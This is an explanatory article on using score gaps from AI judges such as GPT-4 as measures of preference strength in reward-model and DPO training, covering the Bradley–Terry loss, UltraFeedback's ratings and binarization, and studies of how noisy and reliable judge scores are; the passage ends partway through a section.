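# Using score gaps from AI judges as measures of preference strength in reward-model and DPO training

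## Preference pairs, reward models and the idea of preference strength

A large language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus, and then to imitate examples of good answers. In a later stage, called preference training, an annotator marks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the preferred ones. In most projects the annotator used to be a paid human, but increasingly it is an AI judge, another language model prompted to rate or compare answers.

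Suppose an AI judge rates two answers separately and gives them 9 and 4 out of 10. The higher-rated answer becomes the chosen one, and the difference of 5 is the score gap. Several training methods treat this gap as a measure of preference strength, meaning how much better the chosen answer is. These methods all start from the same standard loss, the quantity that training tries to minimize.

### What a comparison keeps and what it drops

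A preference pair consists of a prompt, an answer marked as chosen and an answer marked as rejected. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives two examples from a dataset of human judgments. The first prompt is a request for some common data structures. The chosen answer explains arrays, linked lists and stacks, while the rejected answer is just the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". The second prompt is a question about what people mean by the "nuclear family". Both answers are accurate, but the chosen one is a little more formal and informative. The annotators also stated how much they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. The first improvement was valued at 6.34 and the second at 0.13, a ratio of almost fifty to one.

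An ordinary preference dataset doesn't store those two numbers. It records each pair only as a win for the chosen answer, so it shows which answer was preferred but not how strongly.

This loss of information matters when a model has to give up something on one prompt to gain on another. Whitfill and Slocum describe a case with three prompts, in which one model corrects a dangerous medical error and a rival does slightly better on the other two, so the rival wins two of the three comparisons. If the medical correction is worth 100 and the other improvements are worth 0.2 each, the rival is still much worse overall.

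Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm that receives only binary comparisons can always select the best of the models available to it. The proof needs only two models and two prompts, where the first model answers the first prompt better and the second model answers the second prompt better. Suppose two developers agree on both verdicts, but one cares more about the first prompt and the other about the second. Their comparison data are identical, so any algorithm must give both developers the same model, which is wrong for one of them. The theorem doesn't establish how often the wrong choice occurs in practice, but such trade-offs do occur. In an ordinary preference-training run that Whitfill and Slocum tracked, the average loss fell, yet 27% of the validation prompts ended with a higher loss than they had at the start.

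The theorem does not show that graded labels are always better. *When Less Is More* (2025) argues that binary feedback can outperform graded comparisons at recovering a ranking. However, a ranking requires only the direction of each preference, whereas the theorem concerns weighing one improvement against another.

### The Bradley–Terry model and the reward-model loss

Training on pairs requires some assumption that links the quality of answers to the choices annotators make. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also apply to sports results. It gives every answer a number, its reward r, and sets the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B at

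P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives about 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95.

A reward model is a network that learns such numbers from preference pairs. Developers typically take a language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. Write z for the reward difference, the model's reward for the chosen answer minus its reward for the rejected one. Under the Bradley–Terry model the probability of the label in the dataset is σ(z), and maximising the likelihood of all the labels means minimising, on average over the pairs, the loss

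−log σ(z).

The slope of this loss determines how strongly each pair affects the model's update. Its size is 1 − σ(z), the probability the model currently gives to the wrong answer.

| Reward difference z | Probability σ(z) | Loss −log σ(z) | Size of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The plain loss weights pairs only by the model's current error on them. If the model puts both the "#NAME?" pair and the "nuclear family" pair at z = 1, they get the same push.

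In principle, the Bradley–Terry model can recover preference strength from binary labels through their frequencies. If 100 annotators compare the same two answers and 73 choose the first, the loss is smallest at z = log(73/27), or about 1. A more lopsided vote would give a larger z. But real datasets rarely contain many votes on the same pair. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early paper on training models with human comparisons of summaries, usually collected one label per comparison to cover more comparisons. Its labelers agreed with one another 72% of the time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports nearly the same rate, 72.6%, for about 40 contractors. A single label from such a group is noisy, but the loss treats it as certain.

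*Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024) explains that a binary label amounts to a target probability of 1, which σ(z) reaches only when z is infinite. The loss therefore keeps falling as the model separates two answers further, even if they are nearly equally good. In practice, the separation stops growing partly because training ends. The summarisation team made one pass over its data, as did Meta's researchers in *Llama 2* (2023), who had found that longer training could lead to overfitting.

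A reward model shares what it learns across pairs, so a quality that annotators favour consistently will earn a larger reward than one they disagree about. But consistency is only a proxy for importance. Whitfill and Slocum compare two improvements to an answer, fixing one obvious spelling mistake and replacing dangerous medical advice with sound advice. Nearly everyone would choose the better answer in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model assigns both improvements about the same reward difference.

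They also tested this on data. They trained one model on binary labels and another on the stated payments, then compared each model's reward differences with held-out payments. The second model's squared error was 56% smaller. This is good evidence that the payments contain a learnable signal, but weaker evidence against the Bradley–Terry model, because a model trained to predict payments should predict them better than one trained only on binary labels.

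### The same loss without a reward model

A reward model is normally a means to an end. The next step trains the policy, the language model that will actually answer users, to produce answers with high reward. Left unchecked, the policy would drift into strange text on which the reward model is unreliable, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model, usually the policy's own starting point. The quantity to maximise is

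average reward − β × KL(policy, reference).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. Their starting point is a known result about the policy that maximises this quantity exactly. For a prompt x and an answer y, that policy satisfies

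π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where π is the policy's probability of the answer, π_ref is the reference model's, and Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Z(x) can't be computed in practice because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels. The remaining term, β log(π/π_ref), is the implicit reward. It is positive if training has made an answer more likely than it was under the reference model, and negative if training has made it less likely.

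Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, puts the implicit reward into the loss from the previous section. With y_c for the chosen answer and y_r for the rejected one,

z = β log(π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)) − β log(π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x)),

and the loss is again −log σ(z). In reward-model training z is a difference between two outputs of a separate network, and in DPO it is a difference between two log ratios computed from the policy itself. As a function of z the two losses are identical. Any change to the loss that brings in preference strength through z can therefore serve both, as Kim and colleagues point out for their own method.

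DPO has the same weakness. Each pair's effect on training depends on how wrong the current z is, and this weighting contains no information about how much better the chosen answer was. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without the weighting could make the language model degenerate.

### Why the size of the reward matters

If later training used only the order of the answers, the size of z would be of little interest. The formula for the best policy shows otherwise. Divide the policy's probability for one answer by its probability for another, and Z(x) cancels again:

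log(π(y₁)/π(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β.

The optimal policy depends exponentially on the full reward difference, so a small difference can have a large effect. If the reference model finds two answers equally likely and β is 0.1, a reward difference of 0.2 makes the better answer about 7 times as likely as the other, and a difference of 0.4 makes it about 55 times as likely. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme example with β at 0.001, which it describes as a common value. A reward difference of 0.1 then makes the better answer 2.6 × 10⁴³ times as likely. These ratios describe the mathematical optimum of the training objective, which a real training run may not reach.

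The size of a reward difference can also determine which answer is more likely after training. In another example from GX-Chen and colleagues, two answers have rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, but the worse answer's log probability under the reference model is higher by 1.9. The better answer overtakes it only when β is below 0.25/1.9, or about 0.13. If the reward difference is halved, the order of the rewards stays the same, but β has to be below about 0.07.

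Rewards appear in the formula only as r/β, so multiplying every reward by a constant c has the same effect as dividing β by c. If all the rewards are twice as large as they should be, doubling β restores the intended optimal policy. Adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt also leaves the optimal policy unchanged, as Rafailov and colleagues prove. But no choice of β can correct an uneven distortion, in which some reward differences are too large relative to others. If a reward model doubles the differences on cooking questions but not on medical questions, the policy will move too far on cooking questions or not far enough on medical ones.

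The gap between rewards also affects how quickly a policy learns. Reward models are usually judged by their accuracy, the share of pairs they put in the right order, which doesn't measure the size of the gap. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that training is very slow when a reward model gives nearly equal rewards to the answers a policy is likely to produce, however accurate the model is. Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can even be slower than training with a very inaccurate one. The proof of that comparison covers a simplified kind of policy, but experiments on language models of up to 8 billion parameters support the general pattern. Scaling up all the rewards doesn't help much, because developers commonly normalise rewards before using them, so the useful measure is the gap between answers relative to the other rewards.

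According to *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the difference between the rewards a model assigns to two responses should have the correct sign and the correct magnitude. Binary labels supervise the sign directly, but they supervise the magnitude only through how often one response is preferred to the other, which most datasets do not record.

### From human grades to AI scores

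Researchers began asking annotators early on how strong their preferences were. Labelers for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* used a nine-point scale to rate how confident they were that one summary was better, not how much better it was. In *WebGPT* (2021), a project on answering questions using a web browser, each preference had a strength between −1 and 1, but the reward model was trained only on the sign, with ties given a target probability of one half.

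Meta's annotators for *Llama 2* labelled their chosen answer "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure", and Meta used these grades to set a margin in the reward model's loss. On Meta's safety test set, the safety reward model agreed with the human choice on 94.3% of the "significantly better" pairs, 76.3% of the "better" pairs, 65.7% of the "slightly better" pairs and 55.3% of the rest, where guessing would score 50%. Human annotators also agreed with one another more often on the clearer pairs. This shows that the stated strength of a preference predicts how reliable its direction is. We can't tell from four verbal grades, however, whether "significantly better" means two or ten times the improvement of "slightly better".

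Meta collected more than a million human comparisons, and labelling on this scale is slow and costly. The summarisation team had to train its labellers, pay them by the hour, discuss disagreements with them on calls and dismiss the weakest performers. An AI judge needs a prompt and computing time, and can rate every answer in a large collection under the same instructions. Subtracting one answer's rating from another's then gives a measure of preference strength without further labelling. UltraFeedback, a public dataset with GPT-4's ratings of answers to about 64,000 prompts, has become a common source of these rating differences.

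Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, call the score differences in UltraFeedback "proxy margins" because they come from language models rather than human judgments. The caution is apt because a 5-point gap records what a judge wrote in response to a particular prompt, and a training method that uses the gap as preference strength assumes that it also reflects a difference between the answers. This raises the questions of whether the gap carries usable information about how much better the chosen answer is, and whether using it in the loss also introduces the judge's biases, such as a tendency to favor long answers, confident wording and a familiar style.

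## How a judge's ratings become a score gap

UltraFeedback has four answers to each prompt and more than one score for each answer. To compute a score gap, a developer has to choose which two answers to compare and which score to use. Both choices affect the size of the gap and sometimes reverse the preference.

### How GPT-4 rated the answers

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *UltraFeedback*, took 63,967 prompts from six existing datasets. For each prompt, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17 and collected one answer from each, for a total of about 256,000 answers. The pool ranged from GPT-4 to much weaker open models such as Alpaca-7B. It deliberately included several sizes of the same model, such as LLaMA2-Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Models from one family tend to write in a similar style, so the researchers hoped that each style would appear in both good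 and bad answers and would not become a proxy for quality.

GPT-4 then rated every answer from 1 to 5 on four aspects. Instruction-following is how closely the answer matches the request, and truthfulness is whether its content agrees with the prompt and with known facts. Honesty is whether the answer expresses uncertainty where the model lacks knowledge, and helpfulness is how useful and informative the answer is. Each aspect had its own rating prompt, which contained all four answers and a description of each score. On instruction-following, for example, a 1 means the answer is irrelevant, a 3 means it partly complies, and a 5 means it meets every requirement. GPT-4 also had to explain each rating in writing.

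In one published record, a user asks about the best time to take vitamin D supplements. For instruction-following, GPT-4 gave a 3 to Falcon-40B-Instruct's answer, a 4 to its own, and a 5 to both LLaMA2-70B-Chat's and UltraLM-13B's. Its reasons for the 3 and the 4 both include a lack of detail. The two answers rated 5 are also the two longest.

Cui and colleagues put all four answers into one prompt to keep the ratings consistent. Consistency matters for a score gap because subtracting two ratings makes sense only if the judge applied the same standard to both. But a rating may also depend on the other answers in the prompt. The same mediocre answer could get a 4 beside three poor ones and a 3 beside three excellent ones.

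Each answer also has an overall score from a separate prompt, which showed GPT-4 one answer at a time and told it to act as a teacher, write specific feedback and finish with a score from 1 to 10. The feedback was meant for training a model that writes critiques. The overall score therefore differs from the aspect ratings in its scale, and also because GPT-4 had to write feedback first and couldn't see the competing answers.

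### One record, two sets of gaps

The usual way to combine the four aspect ratings is to take their mean. The table below shows how the mean can differ from the overall score. The instruction-following ratings come from the vitamin D record, and the other numbers are invented for illustration.

| Answer | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Aspect mean | Overall score |
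|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.50 | 7 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.50 | 7 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.75 | 8 |
| D | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 9 |

Answer C beats answer A by 1.25 on the aspect mean and by 1 on the overall score. But the aspect mean has a range of 4 points and the overall score has a range of 9, so C's lead is 31% of the range on the aspect mean and 11% on the overall score. A training method that rescales the gaps by range would treat the same preference as almost three times as strong under the aspect mean. Answer B beats A by 1 point on the aspect mean but ties with it on the overall score. C beats D by 0.75 on the aspect mean but loses to it by 1 on the overall score.

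The aspect mean is the sum of four whole-number ratings divided by four, so it moves in steps of 0.25. It can take 17 values between 1 and 5, and the gap between two answers with different means can take 16 values, from 0.25 to 4. Whole-number overall scores allow only nine gap sizes. The finer steps don't make the aspect mean more accurate. A one-point difference in a single rating can produce the smallest gap, 0.25.

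Averaging also hides which aspects produced a gap. If an answer gets a 1 for truthfulness, its rival gets a 5, and they tie on the other three aspects, the gap is 1.00. The gap is also 1.00 if the answer is one point worse on all four aspects, although many developers would consider an invented fact much more serious than a slight general weakness. *MAPES* (2026), a method that trains specialised models for different values, avoids this by keeping the four gaps separate. It assigns each pair to the aspect with the largest gap in favour of the chosen answer and discards pairs with no such gap.

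### Choosing two answers out of four

Most training code expects one chosen and one rejected answer per prompt, so developers have to "binarize" the dataset, reducing each set of four answers to a pair. Hugging Face's H4 team made the most widely used binarized version to train a chat model, Zephyr-7B. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) explains that the answer with the highest GPT-4 score becomes the chosen one, and the rejected one is picked at random from the other three. The score used is the overall score. This version has 61,100 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs, according to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026).

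The random pick has a large effect on the gap. If we apply the same rule to the aspect means in the table, C is the chosen answer and the gap is 0.25, 0.75 or 1.25, depending on whether B, D or A is picked as the rejected answer. Always rejecting the worst answer would make the gap 1.25. Whether this prompt produces a weak or a strong preference therefore depends partly on chance. Each gap still describes its own pair correctly if the ratings are right, but a dataset's average gap depends as much on the selection rule as on the answers.

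The gap also depends on which models answered. Stanford AIMS Lab's *UltraFeedback* page lists the mean GPT-4 rating for each of the 17 models. GPT-4 has the highest mean, 4.498, followed by GPT-3.5-turbo at 4.483, while Falcon-40B-Instruct and Pythia-12B tie for the lowest at 2.602. Gaps between individual answers can be much larger than the gaps between these averages. When a user asked for answers in the voice of Shrek, Vicuna-33B got a 5 for agreeing in character and inviting questions, while Bard got a 1 for replying only "Ogre."

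When training uses only the direction of each preference, the strength of the models that wrote the answers seems to matter little. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) sorted these models into top, middle and bottom groups by their mean aspect scores and built preference pairs within each group. Models trained on the three sets performed about equally well overall. The paper concludes that GPT-4's choices between answers matter more than the quality of the models that wrote them.

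Those choices also reflect what GPT-4 was asked to rate, and none of the four aspects is safety. *Helpful or Safe* re-scored 500 random binarized pairs with other reward models. Two general-purpose models scored the chosen answer higher in 73.0% and 74.6% of the pairs, but a model trained on safety data did so in only 45.2%, slightly below chance. Cui and colleagues did not set out to include safety-related conversations, so the safety model may have had little relevant content to score in many pairs. Still, a large score gap in this dataset gives no assurance that the chosen answer is the safer one.

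### False tens in the overall score

Argilla, a data-annotation company, found a more basic problem when it sorted the binarized pairs by the chosen answer's score. *Introducing Notus* reports that some answers had the maximum overall score of 10 but a highly negative critique. *Model Card for Notus 7B v1* says Argilla first identified hundreds of such cases, then narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples. Argilla reported the bug to UltraFeedback's repository and told the H4 team, which ran an extra experiment to check Argilla's alternative.

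If each example is one answer, 2,000 errors affect less than 1% of the dataset. They matter more than that because an answer with a false 10 outscores almost any rival, so the selection rule will usually make it the chosen one. Suppose a bad answer deserves a 2 and its rival has a 7. The false 10 turns a gap of 5 in the rival's favour into a gap of 3 in the bad answer's favour. An ordinary loss would count this as one wrong label among many, but a method that relies on the gap would also treat it as a fairly strong preference.

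Argilla's release uses the mean of the aspect ratings instead of the overall score. It takes the answer with the highest mean as the chosen one and a random lower-rated answer as the rejected one, so the two are never tied. This changed the chosen answer for about 30,000 of the 63,000 prompts. The roughly 2,000 false tens can't explain most of those changes. Ties probably explain some, because the choice among answers that share the top score is arbitrary. The rest would be real differences between GPT-4's overall and aspect scores.

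The effect on the trained model was small. Argilla trained a model called Notus on its new pairs, using the same starting model and recipe as Zephyr. On AlpacaEval, a test in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed reference model, Notus won 91.4% of the comparisons and Zephyr 90.6%. The test has 805 questions, so the difference is about seven answers. On MT-Bench, another test of chat quality, Notus scored 7.30 and Zephyr 7.34. One likely reason is that two candidates for the top score are often both better than a random third answer, so the preferred answer in the pair is still the better one whichever candidate is picked. Both models were trained with ordinary DPO, which ignores the size of the score gap, so the comparison doesn't show how much the choice of score would matter to a method that uses the gap.

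Argilla described the aspect mean as a temporary solution while it worked on repairing the original data, and left open whether corrected overall scores would work better. Some copies of the dataset may still contain the false tens, so it helps to check for them before computing gaps from the overall score. Argilla also warned that UltraFeedback includes prompts from TruthfulQA, a common test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods. A model trained on those prompts can get a misleadingly high score on that test.

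### How many gaps are close to zero

GPT-4 often gives two answers the same score. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) lists these ties as one likely reason an independent reward model agreed with UltraFeedback's preferences only about 75% of the time. A binarized version that keeps tied pairs still labels one answer as chosen and the other as rejected, and the standard loss treats this arbitrary label as certain.

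Nath, Volozin and colleagues (2025) report in *DPL* that about 17% of pairs have a gap near zero. It is unclear which score they used. They describe ratings from 1 to 10, which fits the overall score, but they cite a cleaned version of Argilla's release, which is based on aspect means. If they used aspect means with Argilla's rule, these pairs would have very small gaps but no exact ties, since the rule excludes them. If they used overall scores, many of the pairs could be exact ties. The share would also change with the selection rule, so the 17% figure doesn't apply to every version of UltraFeedback.

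Cui and colleagues had four answers to each of 63,967 prompts. Four answers make six possible pairs, so they could have trained on 383,802 pairs, but they used 340,025. The missing 11% may be mostly ties, although Cui and colleagues don't explain why they left those pairs out.

### UltraRM, an early use of the gap

Cui and colleagues used those pairs to train a reward model called UltraRM from the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA2. Like Meta's loss for *Llama 2*, UltraRM's loss subtracts a margin from the reward difference, but the margin is based on numeric scores instead of verbal grades. It is the absolute difference between the two answers' scores, rescaled to be greater than 0 and at most 1. If the rescaling divides by the largest possible gap, a gap of 0.25 between the answers' mean aspect scores gives a margin of about 0.06, and a gap of 4 gives a margin of 1.

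UltraFeedback supplied 45% of the 749,702 training pairs. The rest came from three datasets of human preferences: Stanford SHP (votes from online communities), OpenAI's comparisons of summaries, and Anthropic's comparisons of helpful answers. Pairs with only a ranking got a margin of zero. Cui and colleagues trained two versions on all four datasets, one with aspect means and the other with overall scores, and a third on UltraFeedback alone, with aspect means. The table shows how often each version agreed with human preferences, in percent.

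| Training data | Anthropic Helpful | WebGPT | OpenAI summaries | Stanford SHP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspect means and human datasets | 71.0 | 65.2 | 74.0 | 73.7 | 71.0 |
| Overall scores and human datasets | 71.0 | 62.0 | 73.0 | 73.6 | 69.9 |
| Aspect means only | 66.7 | 65.1 | 66.8 | 68.4 | 66.8 |

The aspect means did better by 1.1 points on average, and about three quarters of that advantage comes from WebGPT. WebGPT is also the most informative of the four tests, because none of the versions trained on its comparisons. The other three tests use the same sources as the human training data, which both mixed versions shared, so similar results are expected there. The version trained only on UltraFeedback did almost as well on WebGPT as the best version, which suggests that the human datasets added little there.

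Cui and colleagues offer two explanations for the weaker result with overall scores. Rating separate aspects may be more precise than giving one overall number, and showing GPT-4 all four answers together may make its ratings more consistent. The false tens could also explain the result, if they were in the training data. The experiment can't separate these explanations because changing the score changed several things at once, including which answer counted as chosen in some pairs and how large the margins were.

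For the same reason, the comparison doesn't test the margin. A test would require training two reward models on identical pairs with identical labels, one with margins from the score gap and one with every margin set to zero, which Cui and colleagues did not do. UltraRM's accuracy shows that a reward model can learn a good deal about human preferences from GPT-4's ratings, but not whether the size of the gap contributed anything beyond its direction.

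Using UltraRM to pick the best of 16 answers from the chat model UltraLM-13B raised the win rate on AlpacaEval from 76.5% to 91.5%. But GPT-4 both supplied the ratings and judged these comparisons, so some of the improvement may reflect preferences peculiar to GPT-4. As with the accuracy results, there is also no comparison with a version of UltraRM trained without a margin.

### Numeric scores in later datasets

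A binarized dataset can keep the scores. The H4 team's version keeps them for both answers, and *iREPO* (2024) uses them to compute a graded training target instead of a simple win. Argilla's version keeps them too, as *Direct Alignment of Language Models via Quality-Aware Self-Refinement* (2024) notes. Argilla also built the UltraFeedback procedure into distilabel, its software for creating datasets. The tool outputs a numeric rating for each answer, with an added option to ask for an overall rating in a single prompt.

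Stored scores are useful only while they agree with the label. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) relabelled the binarized pairs with PairRM, a model that compares two answers. This made the labels consistent with the rest of the paper's data. But in any pair whose label PairRM reversed, the gap between GPT-4's old scores would have the wrong sign.

The distribution of gaps differed widely between two datasets from 2026. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compared several ways of selecting pairs for the UltraFeedback prompts. With a selection method modelled on the original dataset's, the chosen answers had a mean score of 4.747 and the rejected ones 3.810, a difference of 0.94. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on an open family of models, describes 245,898 pairs that also have scores on four aspects. Its developers paired the best and worst answers to each prompt from a pool of models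 with very unequal abilities, and the mean gap was 3.77 out of a possible 4.

The different judges and model pools must account for part of that contrast. Selecting the highest- and lowest-rated answers makes it much more likely that the chosen answer really is better, and 97.9% of the Apertus pairs are at least two points apart. But it also leaves little variation in preference strength. Half of the gaps are 3.97 or more, and only 5% are below 2.80, so a margin computed from them would be nearly the same for most pairs.

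## How reliably a score gap measures the size of a preference

A training method that uses the score gap as preference strength assumes that each step on the judge's scale stands for the same improvement, so that moving from 3 to 5 is worth as much as moving from 7 to 9. It also assumes that a gap of a given size represents the same difference in quality on every prompt, and that the gap comes mostly from the answers rather than from chance variation in the ratings. A method that only sorts pairs into strong and weak preferences requires only that larger gaps usually go with larger differences in quality.

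### Unequal steps

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a statistical model from educational testing to describe what may lie behind an integer score. In this model, the judge has a continuous impression of an answer's quality, and the score is the number of the band that the impression falls into. The bands need not be equally wide. Suppose an answer needs a quality of 50 out of 100 to get a 4 and 90 to get a 5. Answers with qualities of 52 and 88 then have a score gap of zero because both get a 4, while answers with qualities of 89 and 91 have a gap of 1, although they are almost equally good.

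A judge can also rank answers well and still get the size of the differences wrong. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compared an AI judge with one human rater on 20 pairs of code samples. Each pair contained the raw output of a decompiler, a program that reconstructs source code from compiled software, and a version that a language model had cleaned up. The judge's ranking correlated with the human's at 0.77, but its average score gap was 2.8 times the human's. With one rater and so few pairs, we can't tell which was closer to the truth. Almost all of their disagreement was about the raw output, so multiplying the judge's gaps by a single factor wouldn't make them match the human's, and changing β couldn't correct the distortion in training.

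### Why subtraction adds noise

Write each rating as the answer's quality on the judge's scale, q, plus an error, e. With c for the chosen answer and r for the rejected one,

score gap = (q_c − q_r) + (e_c − e_r).

If the errors in the two ratings are independent and each has variance σ², the error in the gap has variance 2σ², so it is typically about 1.4 times as large as the error in one rating. Subtraction also removes whatever the two answers have in common, so the gap can contain less signal than a single rating as well as more noise.

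A score gap can be proportionally noisier than the ratings it is calculated from. In a hypothetical dataset, ratings have a variance of 100. Differences between prompts account for 70 of this, because some prompts get better answers all round. Real differences between answers to the same prompt account for 20, and noise accounts for 10, or 10% of the variance. Subtracting one answer's rating from another's for the same prompt cancels the prompt's contribution and doubles the other two, to 40 and 20, so noise makes up a third of the variance in gaps. The share is smaller if the judge makes the same error on both answers, since shared errors cancel. That may happen when one rating prompt contains both answers, as with UltraFeedback's aspect ratings.

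The usual way of building pairs tends to inflate score gaps, because the answer with the higher score becomes the chosen one, and errors that raise an answer's score make it more likely to be chosen. If a judge rates four equally good answers with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest score will exceed the lowest by about 2 points on average. A dataset that pairs the highest-rated answer with the lowest-rated one would then show an average preference of about 2 points between equally good answers.

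Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) measured how much ratings vary from run to run in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*. They had 12 open models rate answers to 5,000 prompts from a public preference dataset, scoring each answer ten times at a temperature of 0.7. Even the steadiest judges, such as Qwen2.5 70B, gave an answer its most frequent score only 70–80% of the time. The least steady, including Llama 8B, did so 40–50% of the time. If a judge does so 75% of the time and its runs are independent, both answers in a pair get their most frequent scores only about 56% of the time.

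Setting the temperature to zero makes the ratings repeatable, but they may still depend on arbitrary details of the prompt. According to *Overview of the NTCIR-19 Automatic Evaluation of LLMs 2 (AEOLLM-2) Task* (2026), one team in this evaluation contest found that reordering the criteria changed scores far more than repeating the same prompt did. Repeated runs alone can therefore make a judge look more precise than it is.

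### Overall agreement and agreement within a prompt

Developers often check a judge by correlating its scores with human ratings over a large collection of answers. A high correlation doesn't show that the score gaps are right. A judge could give every answer to an easy prompt a 90 and every answer to a hard prompt a 50. If people also generally rate answers to the easy prompt higher, the correlation will be high even though the judge's gap between any two answers to the same prompt is zero.

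*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured this difference on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. The main analysis used four answers per prompt, all from Llama models with 70 or 405 billion parameters. GPT-5 rated each answer separately from 0 to 100 for helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, without writing an explanation. The data included a reference label between 0 and 1 for each answer, which Landesberg used as the measure of true quality but acknowledges is only a proxy.

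Across all answers, the judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference labels. Within prompts, after subtracting each prompt's average from both, the correlation was 0.27. The drop is large because most of the variation was between prompts (74% for the judge's scores and 81% for the reference labels).

The within-prompt correlation of 0.27 is the relevant figure for score gaps. Subtracting one answer's score from another's cancels the prompt average, so 0.27 is also the correlation between the judge's gaps and the reference-label gaps over all pairs of answers to the same prompt. The judge's gaps therefore accounted for about 7% (0.27 squared) of the variation in the reference gaps. The judge's gaps were also small, averaging only 9 points out of 100 when the reference labels differed by 0.5, half their full range.

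GPT-5 could give 101 different scores but used only about 20, and it gave both answers the same score in 66.5% of pairs. The reference labels tied in 16.1%. When neither tied, GPT-5 agreed with the reference on the better answer 67.6% of the time. If each tie counts as a coin toss, agreement falls to 55.2%. Picking GPT-5's top-rated answer out of four, with ties broken at random, found the best one 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick. This achieved 21.0% of the improvement over a random pick that a perfect choice would have brought.

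Landesberg repeated the test with five other judges on a sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Correlation overall | Correlation within prompts | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Every judge's correlation is lower within prompts than overall, but the differences between judges are much larger than this drop. Choosing GPT-5.2 over Llama-3.3-70B raises the correlation by more than any judge's drop. The correlation also fell from 0.38 overall to 0.30 within prompts on 512 mathematics problems, where each answer is either right or wrong, so imperfect reference labels aren't the only cause.

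The choice of test answers can hide the weakness. Adding a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt raised GPT-5's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, although its scores for the other answers did not change. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a related problem with reliability coefficients from psychology. In its example, the set of answers, rather than the judge, largely determines the coefficient of 0.52, and even a judge that made no errors would get the same value.

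### Ties that hide a preference

A judge that gives two answers the same score may still be able to tell them apart. Landesberg tested this by showing the same GPT-5 model both answers at once and asking which was better, with ties allowed. On 7,000 matched pairs, separate scores tied 59.8% of the time and direct comparisons 3.9%. Agreement with the reference, again counting ties as coin tosses, rose from 60.5% with separate scores to 80.6% with direct comparison. The sample includes 500 easy pairs with a deliberately bad answer, which raise both agreement figures.

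Separate scores tied on 3,662 pairs for which the reference labels showed a preference. When the model compared the responses directly, it preferred one in 97.9% of these pairs, and 78.5% of those preferences were correct. The model could therefore detect a difference in many of the pairs with a score gap of zero. A loss that used the gap as a margin or a weight would treat these pairs as weak preferences or ignore them.

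Rescaling the scores afterwards with an increasing function can't separate tied answers or correct a reversed preference, because equal scores stay equal and unequal scores keep their order. Across the five judges in the table, a calibration of this kind raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but left the quality of the chosen answers practically unchanged. Calibration may still help make the steps on a scale more even.

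Landesberg studied how well a fixed judge selects among answers and did not train any model on its scores. Selection and training both depend on score differences between answers to the same prompt. But selection relies on a few scores for one prompt, whereas training combines many thousands of pairs, so random errors can partly average out during training. Systematic errors, such as a bias toward long or confidently worded answers, don't average out.

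### Scores that bunch together

The 12 judges that Girrbach and colleagues tested gave most answers high scores on a scale from 1 to 10. Chosen answers often averaged above 8, and several judges gave even rejected answers an average between 7 and 8. The table shows how often each judge scored the chosen answer higher, in agreement with GPT-4's preference, and how often it gave both answers the same score. The tie rates are the difference between the paper's two agreement rates, one counting ties as correct and the other as wrong.

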